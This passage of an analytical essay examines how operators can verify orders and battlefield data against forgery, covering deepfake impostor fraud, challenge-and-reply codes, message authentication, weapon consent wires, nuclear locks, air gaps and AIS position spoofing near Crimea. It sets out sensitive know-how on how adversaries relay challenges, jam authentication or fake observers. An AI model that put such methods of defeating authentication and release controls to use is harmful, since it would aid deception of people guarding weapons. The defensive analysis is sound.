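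Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that the fraudsters compromised none of the company's systems, so they did not reach even access level 1. Arup's phone numbers still reached the right people. If the clerk had called the finance chief on a number from the company directory, the real finance chief would almost certainly have answered and denied giving the order. The clerk had time to call, because the transfers were spread over a week, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A call after the first transfer would still have prevented the other fourteen. The fraud came to light when the clerk later spoke to head office.

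The clerk had looked for a second source and seemed to find several in the other participants at the meeting, but one group of fraudsters had faked them all. A callback to a number in the invitation would also have failed, because the same group had supplied the number.

### The impersonated officials

The 2025 impersonations of US officials were closer to a false order, because the impostors used the names of people who give orders. In mid-June somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that this person contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, reports that one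 official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". A few weeks earlier, contacts of Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, had received calls in what sounded like her voice. The calls did not come from her number, but the caller seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone.

These were part of a campaign that the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dates back to at least 2023. The impostors typically open with a text message on a subject the victim knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted service. There they have asked about trade and security policy, requested money and proposed meetings with the president.

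Moving to an encrypted service keeps outsiders from reading the conversation, but it does not establish who is at the other end, and here the impostor chose the service. In May 2025 the FBI advised people to find the official's telephone number independently and call it. A call to Rubio's office would have settled within minutes whether the message was real. Checking the number on an incoming call is less reliable, because callers can falsify it.

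Criminals try to prevent callbacks because they know a callback would defeat them. Arshad describes a California mother who heard what sounded like her kidnapped daughter crying. A man then gave her orders for five hours, told her not to speak and had her wire $5,400 to Mexico. The deception ended when she called her daughter, who had been at work all day. An operator who receives an urgent order from a superior is under similar pressure, so callbacks work best as a fixed rule that nobody has to justify following.

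Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, argues that a callback forces an attacker to compromise two independent channels at once. An adversary at access level 3 has already compromised both. Level 2 is enough if the office runs its telephones over its computer network, as many now do. Even a callback that reaches the right person may add no new information about the facts, as happened when a controller read the Aeroperú crew's own false altitude back to them.

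### Code words and private questions

An operator who cannot trust the line must ask for something the adversary doesn't know. Fortune (2024) reported in July that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller's slightly mechanical intonation made the executive suspicious, so he asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

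The question worked because the caller knew only what Vigna sounded like. An adversary at level 2 who had read the two men's messages might have known the title. A code word agreed in person, as the FBI recommends to families, avoids this problem. But anyone who overhears the word can reuse it, so at level 3 it is safe only once.

It also matters whether the caller or the operator has to prove their identity first. The impostors in the FBI's account have persuaded victims to hand over authentication codes, which let the impostors copy the victims' contact lists. Similarly, an impostor who gets an operator to say the code word first can use it in the next forged order.

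### Challenges from a one-time list

Armies have long dealt with impostors on the radio, and they call this kind of impersonation imitative deception. The U.S. Army teaches its radio operators a system of challenge and reply. Both stations hold the same printed table. The station that receives a call reads out two letters, and the caller must find the matching reply. The example in the U.S. Army's *Authentication Table* pairs the challenge "Charlie, Xray" with the reply "India". The called station always challenges first, which keeps an impostor from calling stations to collect valid replies.

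Someone guessing a one-letter reply is right about once in 26 tries, so a correct reply is 26 times likelier to come from someone with the table. That is far better evidence than listening provides, which is a factor of about two. A second challenge raises the factor to 676. If the reply does not come within 15 seconds, the U.S. Army has the operator issue a new challenge, which leaves an impostor little time to get the answer from a genuine station. A reply is secret only until someone overhears it, so the strongest form takes each reply from a list that both sides use once and then destroy.

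An adversary who controls the line at level 3 can defeat even a perfect challenge-and-reply list without breaking it. When the operator issues a challenge, the adversary passes it to the real commander and lets the correct reply through. That reply authenticates the commander but not the order, so the adversary can then change the order, for instance by replacing "hold" with "release" in a cloned voice.

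The remedy is to make the reply depend on the order itself. In cryptography this is a message authentication code:

*r* = F(*K*, *c*, *m*)

Here *K* is a secret that both sides share, *c* is the challenge and *m* is the exact text of the order. F is a calculation that nobody can reproduce without *K*. If the adversary changes "hold" to "release", *m* changes and the reply no longer matches. The calculation is too long to do by hand, so each side needs a small device. These devices must stay off the network, or the adversary could read *K*.

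### Orders checked against sealed material

Sometimes the operator cannot answer, for example during radio silence. For this case the U.S. Army uses transmission authentication, in which the sender adds the next unused pair of letters from a numbered list and every receiver checks the pair against its own copy of the list. Nuclear forces use a stricter version. An American missile crew keeps sealed codes in a locked safe and compares them with the code that arrives in a launch order.

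Sealing the codes prevents anyone from learning a code by watching the crew, who don't know it themselves until the order comes, and a broken seal shows that someone has looked. If a code has six characters drawn from letters and digits, a forger has one chance in about 2.2 billion of guessing it, even with control of every network and telephone. Each order must have a different code, or an adversary could intercept a genuine code and attach it to a different order.

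To forge an order authenticated with printed codes, an adversary has to steal or copy the codes, or corrupt someone who prints, carries or keeps them. That is a different and usually slower kind of attack, because it takes people and physical access. Even then, a matching code proves only that the sender had the codes.

Strong codes also make it easier to block a real order. If interference garbles one character in 20, a one-letter reply fails 5% of the time and a six-character code fails 26%. An adversary who cannot forge a code may jam it instead, so that the operator rejects a genuine order. Sending the code several times helps but adds delay.

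The U.S. Army warns that authentication becomes less reliable when radio conditions are poor, that operators tend to relax their procedures when traffic is heavy, and that radio nets are especially open to deception when combat is imminent or under way. The check is therefore weakest when a forger has most reason to try. A U.S. Army pocket card lists fixed occasions for soldiers to authenticate, which leaves less to their judgment under stress. The list includes directions such as "Shift fire" and "Turn off the radio" and some cancellations, so it covers false orders to stop as well as false orders to act.

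### What can a meeting or a courier add?

When two people meet in person, their conversation doesn't pass through equipment that an adversary could compromise. The operator can see the other person, ask anything, and compare an identity card with a face. To fake this, an adversary needs a human impostor or a corrupt officer, and network access provides neither. The drawback is that someone has to be physically present.

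A courier can replace a meeting when the commander and operator are far apart, but only if every handoff is physical. If the courier collects a printed order from a terminal at headquarters, an adversary at level 2 can alter the order before it reaches the printer. The commander has to hand the order to the courier, and the operator needs a way to verify the courier, such as a familiar face or a sealed document.

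The usual example of couriers beating a modern network is Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general who played the enemy commander, sent orders by motorcycle and used light signals to launch aircraft, so his opponents had no radio traffic to intercept. His surprise attack sank 16 ships in the simulation. The organizers then refloated the ships and restricted what his side could do. Van Riper gave up his command in protest and called the exercise scripted.

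US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, replied that it was testing new concepts and could not send thousands of troops home after a few days. It later acknowledged in its own report that the limits on the enemy side had ended up scripting the outcome. Van Riper's critics say the simulation made his attack look more effective than it would have been. Some say it delivered his couriers' messages without a realistic delay, though this claim is mostly repeated secondhand.

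The exercise is weak evidence about false orders, whoever is right about the ships. Van Riper used couriers to avoid being overheard, and nobody tried to send his units a forged message. He could also plan his attack in advance. The exercise supports the claim that a prepared force can act without radio, but it doesn't show whether couriers could confirm an unexpected order in time.

Even a meeting that proves the officer's identity beyond doubt can't rule out falsified data, because an honest officer may deliver a genuine order that is based on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the commander's picture of the target is false. If the operator is 99% sure that the order is genuine, the chance that it is both genuine and based on accurate data is about 89%. Raising the operator's confidence to 99.99% raises that chance only to about 90%.

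A meeting can even make matters worse, because a senior officer who sincerely believes the target is real is harder to refuse than a message on a screen. The operator learns more by asking what evidence supports the order than by asking again whether the order is real. If a patrol saw the launcher and reported it in person, that would be new evidence about the truck on the road, but the drone's video would add nothing because the operator already has it on the screen.

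## What does release hardware kept off the network guarantee?

Release hardware can ensure that a weapon does not act until a person does something physical, such as closing a switch or inserting a key, but it cannot ensure that the person has accurate information. An intruder who controls every screen in a drone's ground station but cannot reach the switch could still fire the missile, but only by deceiving the operator into closing it.

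Even so, the hardware removes the fastest kind of attack, in which an adversary at access level 2 releases the missile by sending a command over the network and nobody gets a chance to refuse. The adversary must instead go through a person, who may notice something odd, call a commander or wait for a patrol.

### A separate wire for consent

Military aircraft send many instructions to their weapons over a data bus, a shared cable that carries digital messages between devices. MIL-STD-1760, the US standard for electrically connecting aircraft and weapons, adds a separate wire for release consent. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (1987), written by the contractor LTV, this wire gives the weapon permission to act on safety-critical commands from the bus. The wire signals consent by voltage rather than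 by a digital message, with at least 15 volts meaning consent and near zero meaning none.

Release consent "is not a firing signal", according to the report. The command to release travels separately, over the bus or to the rack that holds the weapon. The weapon therefore will not respond to an intruder's command to arm, even a correctly formed one, while the release consent wire is dead. Likewise, a short circuit that makes the wire live does nothing without a command.

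The crew can also withdraw consent until the weapon leaves the aircraft. The US standard for bomb racks, *MIL-STD-2088B*, similarly requires that the rack's safety interlock be able to return to its safe position when the intent to release ends or the power goes off.

How much the consent wire protects depends on what can energize it. If an onboard computer can do so by itself, an intruder who controls that computer controls both the command and the consent. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1760 Application Guidelines* (1991) therefore recommend that the wire be energized only after a deliberate act by the crew, such as pulling the trigger, and that the trigger signal travel on its own wires. The guidelines also put at least two switches in the consent circuit, one mechanical and one semiconductor. As with source diversity, the two have different weaknesses. Stray electromagnetic energy is unlikely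 to close the mechanical switch, and vibration is unlikely to close the semiconductor switch, so a single disturbance should not close both.

The guidelines also tie the digital commands to the cockpit switches. A safety-critical message must include a check code calculated from its contents. In the suggested design, the computer can look up the code for an action only while the crew has set the matching switch, so a software fault alone is unlikely to produce a complete command. This protects against errors, but the code comes from a standard calculation that isn't secret, so an intruder who can write messages to the bus could calculate it too.

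Both documents are decades old, and EverySpec's *MIL-STD-1760 Rev. D* lists later versions of the standard up to October 2007, but the principle is still in use. GE Aerospace's *Stores Management System Datasheet* (2022) describes a weapon controller that takes commands from the bus but also has hard-wired lines to enable release or jettison (dropping a weapon unarmed in an emergency). The controller can jettison weapons on the hard-wired signals alone, so a crew that has lost the bus can still drop them.

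The consent wire leaves a large gap because it carries only a yes or a no, while the weapon's target data comes over the bus. If a pilot pulled the trigger over a real rocket launcher while an intruder supplied the coordinates of a farm, the weapon would receive genuine consent and strike the farm. Racks that carry several weapons add a smaller gap. In one design in the 1987 report, the rack receives consent by wire and passes it to individual weapons according to commands from the bus, so false data could select the wrong weapon.

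### Codes and pairs of people

A consent wire stops a weapon from acting without its operator. Nuclear weapons also need protection from an operator, or a thief, who acts without higher authority. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock in the weapon that prevents arming without a code held by that authority. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US safety manual, lists PALs among measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, which is less than a promise to prevent it. It also describes devices that detect tampering and disable the warhead, and separate coded systems for bombers and intercontinental missiles. The simplest measure it lists is removing an essential part and locking it up elsewhere until an order arrives.

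If a crew can release a weapon with a switch, an adversary need only deceive the crew. If release requires a code that somebody else holds, the adversary must also deceive whoever can send it. That person has more advisers and sources than a crew does, although a false picture in the warning system may reach all of them.

The two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, protects against a different failure, a wrong or unauthorized act by one person. Each critical step requires two qualified people, each able to recognize a wrong step by the other. If one officer in 1,000 would launch without authority, and the two officers' failings are independent, both officers would be willing to do so in only one pair in a million.

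The two-person rule protects much less against falsified data, because two officers at one console read the same text. The second officer checks the first officer's conduct but adds no new evidence about whether the text is true.

Requiring two people to act gives more protection when they receive their orders by different routes. Under the Department of Defense manual for American nuclear weapons assigned to allied aircraft, NATO commanders send authority for the mission to the allied unit, and American commanders send authority for release to the American unit that guards the weapons. The guards hand over a weapon only after valid orders have come through both chains. A forger would have to fake both orders, which is harder than deceiving two people who receive the same one. However, this doesn't protect against a false warning that both sets of commanders rely on, because the orders they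 send will be genuine.

### Unique signals and strong links

PALs guard against unauthorized use by people, but a fire or a crash can also send a weapon a false command. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs separated from it. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have in an attack. Donnell (2011) concludes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that a falling bomb experiences much the same conditions whether a crew dropped it or the aircraft came apart. The bomb's sensors cannot distinguish the two cases. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the safety systems of American nuclear weapons, wanted a signal that only a person's decision would produce, and they called it the unique signal.

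It belongs to a design that rests on three principles, which Donnell defines:

| Principle | Definition | How the design uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Predictable separation of the weapon's parts from energy that could operate them | A barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation, and switches called strong links block the way in |
| Incompatibility | Use of energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident | A strong link opens the way only for the unique signal |
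| Inoperability | Predictable inability of the parts to work | An essential part, the weak link, fails for good before the barrier does |

In a fire, for example, the barrier will eventually fail. The weak link has to fail first, so that the weapon can no longer detonate once energy can get inside. The US requires that an accident have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation if the weapon has not yet received its enabling signals. Donnell says that no number of destructive tests would be adequate to confirm such a low rate, so the designers rely on simple physical properties, such as the temperature at which a material melts.

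Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the unique signal to a maze. At each step the strong link receives one of two inputs. The right one moves it forward, and a single wrong one locks it in a safe state. Random choices would get through a 20-step maze about once in a million tries.

Unlike a tossed coin, damaged equipment can produce regular patterns. A chafed cable may send the same pulse repeatedly, and a broken circuit may alternate between two. Nobody can predict what every part of a burning aircraft will do, so the engineers choose a sequence that such equipment is even less likely to produce than a coin would be.

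The channel between the person and the strong link therefore need not be trustworthy. The whole sequence exists only at the two ends. A person keeps it in a removable component, such as a coded key, apart from the weapon system until the moment of use, and the strong link has it built into its mechanism. The cables and computers between them pass on one step at a time, so no fault in them can release the whole sequence, and engineers need to analyze only the two ends.

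Spray and Cooper set three conditions for this: the channel must carry each step separately, must not store the sequence, and must treat every step alike. They criticize systems that break the second condition for convenience, in which the operator types a short code and a device near the weapon expands it into the full sequence. The device then holds the information that was meant to stay out of the channel, and all the equipment leading to it becomes critical again.

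This protection guards against accidents but not against an intruder. The sequence is usually unclassified, and anyone who knows it and controls the channel can send it. Spray and Cooper say that even the seals on the input device serve "a safety, not security, function" and are meant to stop a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

Designers can protect the arrangement against an intruder by adding a message authentication code, as they would for orders sent over an untrusted line. Equipment between the sender and receiver then cannot forge consent, though it can still block the message. Similarly, a broken channel in the nuclear design leaves the weapon safe and unusable.

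### Can a remote operator have a consent wire?

In a crewed aircraft, a few yards of cable connect the trigger to the weapon. A drone can have the same wire between its airframe and its missile, but its operator may be on another continent. The operator's consent has to travel by radio, and something on board has to convert that message into a voltage. If the drone's main computer does the conversion, an intruder in that computer can energize the wire, and the wire then protects against little more than electrical faults.

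A better design would have a small separate receiver control the switch. The receiver would hold its own key, check the authentication code on each consent message, and close the switch only if the message was valid. The main computer could pass messages to the receiver but not create them. Each message would name one missile, one target and a short period of validity, so an intruder could not save it for later. The missile would take its coordinates from the approved message instead of the bus, which would close the gap in MIL-STD-1760.

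The operator's computer also needs protection. If it both displays the target and composes the consent message, an intruder on it can show the operator a launcher and obtain a valid signature on a message that targets a farm. A separate device with its own screen could show the coordinates the operator is about to approve, and the operator could compare them with a position from another source. The operator would then be approving the intended coordinates, but the object identified there as a launcher might still be a farm truck.

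Radio is only one of the possible arrangements, and each gives the adversary a different opening.

| When a person consents | What an adversary can still try | What the armed force gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, at a switch on the drone | Change the target or the picture after takeoff | The chance to respond to new information |
| Just before release, by authenticated radio message | Block the message or deceive the operator | The ability to strike when the link fails |
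| Never after launch, because the drone selects its own targets | Deceive the drone's sensors or corrupt its software | Human judgment about each target |

Consent given before launch is the hardest kind to forge, because a person must be at the drone to give it, but it is also the oldest by the time the weapon acts. A technician who turns a key on the runway can fairly safely approve a strike on a fixed target, such as a bridge. If the target is a truck that may appear three hours later, turning the key proves only that somebody allowed the drone to leave armed.

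Even a bomb dropped from a crewed aircraft relies on consent given before release. Spray and Cooper describe bombs that store the crew's unique signal while attached to the aircraft and pass it to the strong link only after release. If the crew calls off the attack before then, it can erase the stored signal and bring the bomb home safe, but nobody can erase the signal after release.

Requiring an authenticated radio message before a drone fires lets the operator make the final decision using the latest information. But if the drone holds fire without that message, an adversary can stop the attack by jamming the link. An armed force that keeps losing contact with its drones will be tempted to let them finish attacks on their own. An adversary then doesn't need to forge the operator's consent, and the operator can't call off the attack. In that case, the release hardware guarantees that a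 person launched the drone, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the drone hits.

A force can combine the first two arrangements by requiring both a key at takeoff and a radio message before release. An intruder then cannot fire a drone that took off without its key, and stealing the key does not let anyone choose a target in flight. However, if either step is missing, a strike that commanders want cannot go ahead.

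### Never without authority, always when ordered

A weapon should never act without authority and always act when ordered. Each safeguard for the first aim can defeat the second. Suppose that a switch closes by itself once in 1,000 missions and fails to close on command equally often. If the switches fail independently, out of a million missions:

| Arrangement | Releases without a command | Failures to release on command |
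|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two in a row, so that both must close | 1 | About 2,000 |
| Two side by side, so that either is enough | About 2,000 | 1 |
| Two rows of two, side by side | About 2 | About 4 |

The last arrangement greatly improves both figures, so unreliable parts are a solvable problem, but adding switches doesn't determine who should be able to close them. If only one leader holds the code, an enemy can disarm the whole force by killing that leader or cutting the lines. Giving the code to a hundred officers prevents this, but it also gives the enemy a hundred people to deceive or corrupt.

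Commanders resisted coded locks for this reason. In 1960 an American inspection team in Europe found allied aircraft on alert with nuclear bombs attached and allied pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without authority, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

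The inspection helped lead to PALs, but the US military accepted them slowly. Officers accepted them partly because, in a crisis, they could spread locked weapons out to protect them from attack without losing control of them. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region still had no PAL, and fitting them took about two more years. A former launch officer has said that the unlock code for American land-based missiles was for years a row of zeros, which the Air Force denies. If he is right, the missiles had the required locks, but the locks could not have stopped crews from firing.

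The Navy went without PALs on its submarine missiles for decades, because orders may have trouble reaching a submarine and outsiders have little chance of capturing one. It relied instead on procedures that involved much of the crew, and later added a coded control.

The conflict is sharpest after the first order. Blair, Philippe and Weiner explain in *Right of Launch* (2020) that a president who orders a limited nuclear strike can send a selective code, which unlocks only certain missiles for certain targets. But a president about to board a helicopter who fears losing contact has good reason to send codes for further strikes too, or a universal code that unlocks everything. With those codes, the crews can technically launch without hearing from the president again. Ten people control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two "votes" among them are enough to launch.

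Closing the locks again is slow because the National Security Agency has to issue new codes and people have to carry them to every missile base and submarine. According to Blair and colleagues, the change often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines need days or weeks to reach port. If false data misled a president into sending the universal code, the locks could stay open long after everyone knew the alarm was false.

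Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can combine tight control with the flexibility that war requires, and that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes. The second conclusion is a policy argument that the hardware alone cannot settle. The first is hard to dispute, although outsiders cannot check how the codes work today. A force could shorten the dangerous period by giving every code an expiry time, but a weapon might then lock itself again while its commander was out of reach and still wanted it to fire.

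### What does an air gap leave exposed?

An air-gapped device has no network connection to other systems. This stops an intruder from sending it commands remotely, but people can still change the device, and every working weapon needs people to maintain, update and guard it and to supply its parts. Stuxnet reached its target without an outside connection.

Updates are the most regular source of exposure. In the example system from the 1991 U.S. Air Force guidelines, a central memory holds the software and data files, and the weapon computers load them when needed. The same link carries target data. The designers kept the safety-critical software separate so that users could change the rest without repeating the whole safety analysis. This separation limits the damage a bad update can do, but anyone who can alter the central files can influence the computers beside the consent circuit without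 touching the circuit.

A hard-wired control can also depend on data. In the GE Aerospace controller, a crew can start a jettison by wire without the bus, but the order in which the weapons drop can also be programmed over the bus. An inspector who checked only the wire would miss this. Judging how much an air gap protects requires knowing where each setting behind it came from and when someone last loaded it.

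Bought-in parts are harder to check, and keeping hardware off the network doesn't keep out a component that someone altered before delivery. Donnell describes how the nuclear laboratories handle safety-critical parts. They use as few as they can, mark them, control every design change, verify materials and manufacturing with extra care, and test samples from the stockpile throughout a weapon's life. Few drone makers could afford to do this for a whole aircraft, but they might be able to for a receiver and a switch.

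There is good reason to keep release hardware simple, because each added feature brings another file to load or another supplier to trust. A mechanical switch has no software to update, and a technician can see whether it is open. A small receiver with a fixed program needs a visit only when its key changes.

Release hardware kept off the network is still vulnerable to people with access to it. A technician who services the lock may be able to weaken it, and a courier who carries new codes may be able to copy them. The two-person rule and seals on the equipment make it harder for one person to do this unseen. These safeguards help less when both people follow a false work order in good faith, so maintenance instructions for the hardware need the same confirmation as an order to fire.

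The air gap also prevents owners from monitoring the device remotely. A lock with no connection cannot send an alert when someone opens it. Someone has to inspect each lock in person, so tampering can go unnoticed until the next visit. A drone's consent receiver cannot be completely air-gapped, because it must accept radio messages. Its designers can only limit its exposure, by having it accept one short type of radio message and allowing new keys and programs to be loaded only in person, over a cable.

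## What do independent observers add, and do decision-makers heed them?

To learn more about the truck on the road, the operator needs someone who can see it. A lock can hold a missile until the operator consents, but it gives the operator no information about the truck. The ideal observer sees the place directly, reports through a channel outside the operator's network, and has no stake in the official account. Few real observers meet all three conditions.

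A forward observer is a soldier posted within sight of a target, usually to direct artillery fire, who can often tell a launcher from a farm truck within minutes. But the observer's radio may feed the same network as the drone, and an observer whose own side wants the strike may see what headquarters said to expect. A ceasefire monitor reports to an outside body and takes neither side, but needs both sides' permission to move around. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe kept unarmed monitors in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and armed men at checkpoints often turned them back.

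Commercial satellite analysts can examine places they would not be allowed to visit, but they see only the moments when a satellite passes. Ten analysts who buy the same image also count as only one source. Members of the public are often the closest witnesses and may post pictures at once, but an operator seldom knows who they are or what they want. Even so, public cameras were enough to expose false position data for two warships in the Black Sea in June 2021.

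### Two warships near Sevastopol

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the broadcasts, and websites such as MarineTraffic plot them on public maps.

On 18 June 2021 the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen docked in Odessa, Ukraine. Vessel-tracking sites then showed both ships sailing to within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. According to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*, live webcams showed them in Odessa harbor, about 180 miles away, the whole time.

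Comparing several tracking sites would not have exposed the error, because the false positions reached MarineTraffic from a receiver near Odessa and other sites received the same data. The webcams worked on a different physical principle and did not depend on AIS, so even one camera was better evidence than any number of maps drawn from that data.

The trick was repeated within two weeks. On 29 June the sites showed the American destroyer USS Ross five miles off Crimea in the middle of the night. A webcam again showed the ship in Odessa, and The War Zone reported the discrepancy within hours. The US Navy confirmed the next day that the ship had been in port since 27 June.

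On 23 June, between the two false voyages, HMS Defender made a real one, passing Crimea about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile zone that Russia claims. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, points out in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* that the ship was broadcasting its true position that day. If it had not been broadcasting, a forger could have supplied a track that showed it closer to shore or making threatening maneuvers. A harbor webcam could not have exposed that forgery, because the ship really was at sea.

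The case is good evidence that an outside observer can quickly expose falsified data. It is weak evidence that observers prevent wars, because the British and Dutch navies knew where their own ships were and Russia could look at its own naval base. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, says in BBC News' *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* that warships would never use AIS in times of tension and war. The false tracks were more likely to deceive journalists and the public. Bergman told the BBC that the main risk was a false story about where warships were operating.

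### How did Bergman find the other false tracks?

Bergman's investigation began with nine Swedish warships that, according to a Swedish newspaper, AIS had shown on maneuvers on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. At first Bergman could not distinguish them from genuine ones. But AIS messages contain much more than a ship's position, and in the full messages he found a pattern that only the false tracks had.

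He then wrote a program to search a global AIS database for the same pattern. It found nearly 100 warships with suspect tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. Two were Russian, and the rest belonged to NATO members or countries allied with NATO.

A matching pattern only raises suspicion, so Bergman looked for images from two European satellite systems taken at the same time as the tracks. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud and reliably detects ships over 50 meters long. Sentinel-2 takes ordinary pictures, which show more detail but need clear skies. He also confirmed that each identification number belonged to the warship in question by comparing normal AIS tracks with dated photographs of the ships in port.

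For 15 warships from seven countries, he found images that coincided with suspect tracks, and in every case the sea at the stated position was empty. He also checked the same ships at times when their AIS messages looked normal, and each time the image showed a ship in the right place. Without this second check, an empty image might only have meant that the satellites were bad at finding warships.

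Some of the tracks conflicted with several kinds of evidence. AIS placed the American survey ship USNS Bruce C. Heezen in the North Sea on 18 September 2020. The radar image showed two Norwegian trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 meters long, but not the 100-meter survey ship. The false track then entered the Baltic on 23 September. Four days later, an apparently genuine signal placed the ship off Virginia, too far away to reach in that time. AIS also placed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships off Ireland, but the satellite image showed none of them there.

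The work took a few months, much of it spent developing the method. A repeat would be faster, but any check still has to wait for an image. Sentinel-1 covers a given place in Europe about every other day, so a six-hour false track that begins at a random time has about a 6 in 48, or one in eight, chance of coinciding with an image. A forger can reduce that chance to nearly zero by looking up the satellites' orbits, which are public.

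Brief tracks can also be the most provocative. On 26 November 2020 AIS showed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. The track was so short that no image was taken during it. Bergman still suspects it is false, because it has the telltale pattern and because a real incursion would probably have made the news. That inference is reasonable months later, but an officer deciding that afternoon whether to respond could not have relied on the pattern or the lack of news coverage.

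Nobody has established who made the tracks or how they entered the data. Some receivers appeared to pick up ships far beyond their range, including one in Poland that logged a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. The forger was otherwise careful, for example placing most of the tracks near ports and in crowded waters, where warships tend to broadcast. A more careful forger would also remove the pattern that Bergman's search depended on.

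### Can an adversary forge the observer too?

The Odessa webcams were convincing partly because nobody had prepared false footage for them. An adversary who controlled the camera's connection could replay a recording from an ordinary day, as the earlier version of Stuxnet did with sensor readings. With generated video, the adversary would not even need a suitable recording. In 2024, fraudsters deceived a clerk at Arup by faking a whole video conference from public footage. In August 2026, Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported a special operations leader's warning that such deception makes a large conflict more likely. Other officials expected AI to make it still harder to know what is going on. These warnings are informed judgments, but they do not show how often forged pictures deceive military staff.

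An operator can test a webcam by changing what it should show. An operator who can reach a ship's crew by a trusted route can ask them to flash a deck light in a pattern chosen at that moment, then watch for it on the screen. A recording will not contain the pattern. The test is weaker at access level 3, where the adversary may hear the request and add the flashes to a generated picture. In that case, the operator needs a person on the quay to watch the ship directly.

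How a satellite image reaches the operator matters more than how real it looks. Bergman used images from the European Space Agency's satellites, so a forger would have had to alter the agency's data as well as the AIS feed. By contrast, an adversary can post a forged satellite image on social media without special access. The operator should get the original from the satellite's owner, preferably by a route outside the operator's own network.

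Witnesses are even easier to fake. One person can run a hundred accounts that all describe the same explosion, and many honest people can share the same false video. The number of reports is weak evidence until someone establishes how many of the people reporting were there. Pictures from different angles that show the same shadows and damage are stronger evidence because a forger would have to make them all consistent.

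### The NATO experiment

Decision-makers may favor more vivid evidence even when they have accurate reports. In *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, Rauschenbach describes a late 2025 exercise in which experienced NATO planners worked through a fictional crisis. They had detailed, verified reports that no threat was imminent, but they also saw deepfakes, including a fabricated news video, made by Reality Defender, where Rauschenbach works. By her account, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favor of that one video and ordered military action because of it.

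Her account gives neither the number of participants nor the number of planners who supported the order. It also mentions no control group that received the reports without the video, so readers can't tell how much the video affected the outcome. Players in a military exercise usually expect something to happen, so some might have ordered action anyway. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection software, and Rauschenbach concludes that armed forces need such software at every level of command.

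NATO's own publications do not confirm the company's result. The exercise belonged to a yearly program of experiments called the Innovation Continuum, which ended its 2025 cycle in Istanbul that October. Neither NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) nor *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025), from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, mentions a deepfake test. A later review, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026), lists cognitive warfare among the topics for 2026 but does not mention the test. All three present selected highlights, so the omission is no reason to think that the test never happened, but the result still rests on the company's word.

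Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies on the same company post. It adds that the planners' task was to distinguish trustworthy AI from hostile AI, which Rauschenbach does not say. This matters because, if nobody had asked the planners to look for fakes, the exercise tested whether they would think to check the video and provides little evidence about whether they could have recognized it as false.

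If the result is right, it also complicates the advice to listen to outsiders, because the fabricated video looked like independent news coverage and the accurate information came through official reports. Planners who had learned to distrust official reports and believe the press would have done no better. They needed a way to find out where the video came from before acting on it.

### The school in Minab

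On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

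Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said the fault was outdated data, not forgery. But the people who approved the strike were in much the same position as victims of forgery, because a database they trusted held a false entry and the evidence against it was outside that database.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The table combines Bloomberg's findings with a Washington Post satellite-image analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published.

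| Date | What had changed, or who had noticed |
|---|---|
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Separate entrances appear |
| By about 2017 | Walls divide the school from the military area, and a play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Commercial images show bright paint, a football field and assembly areas |
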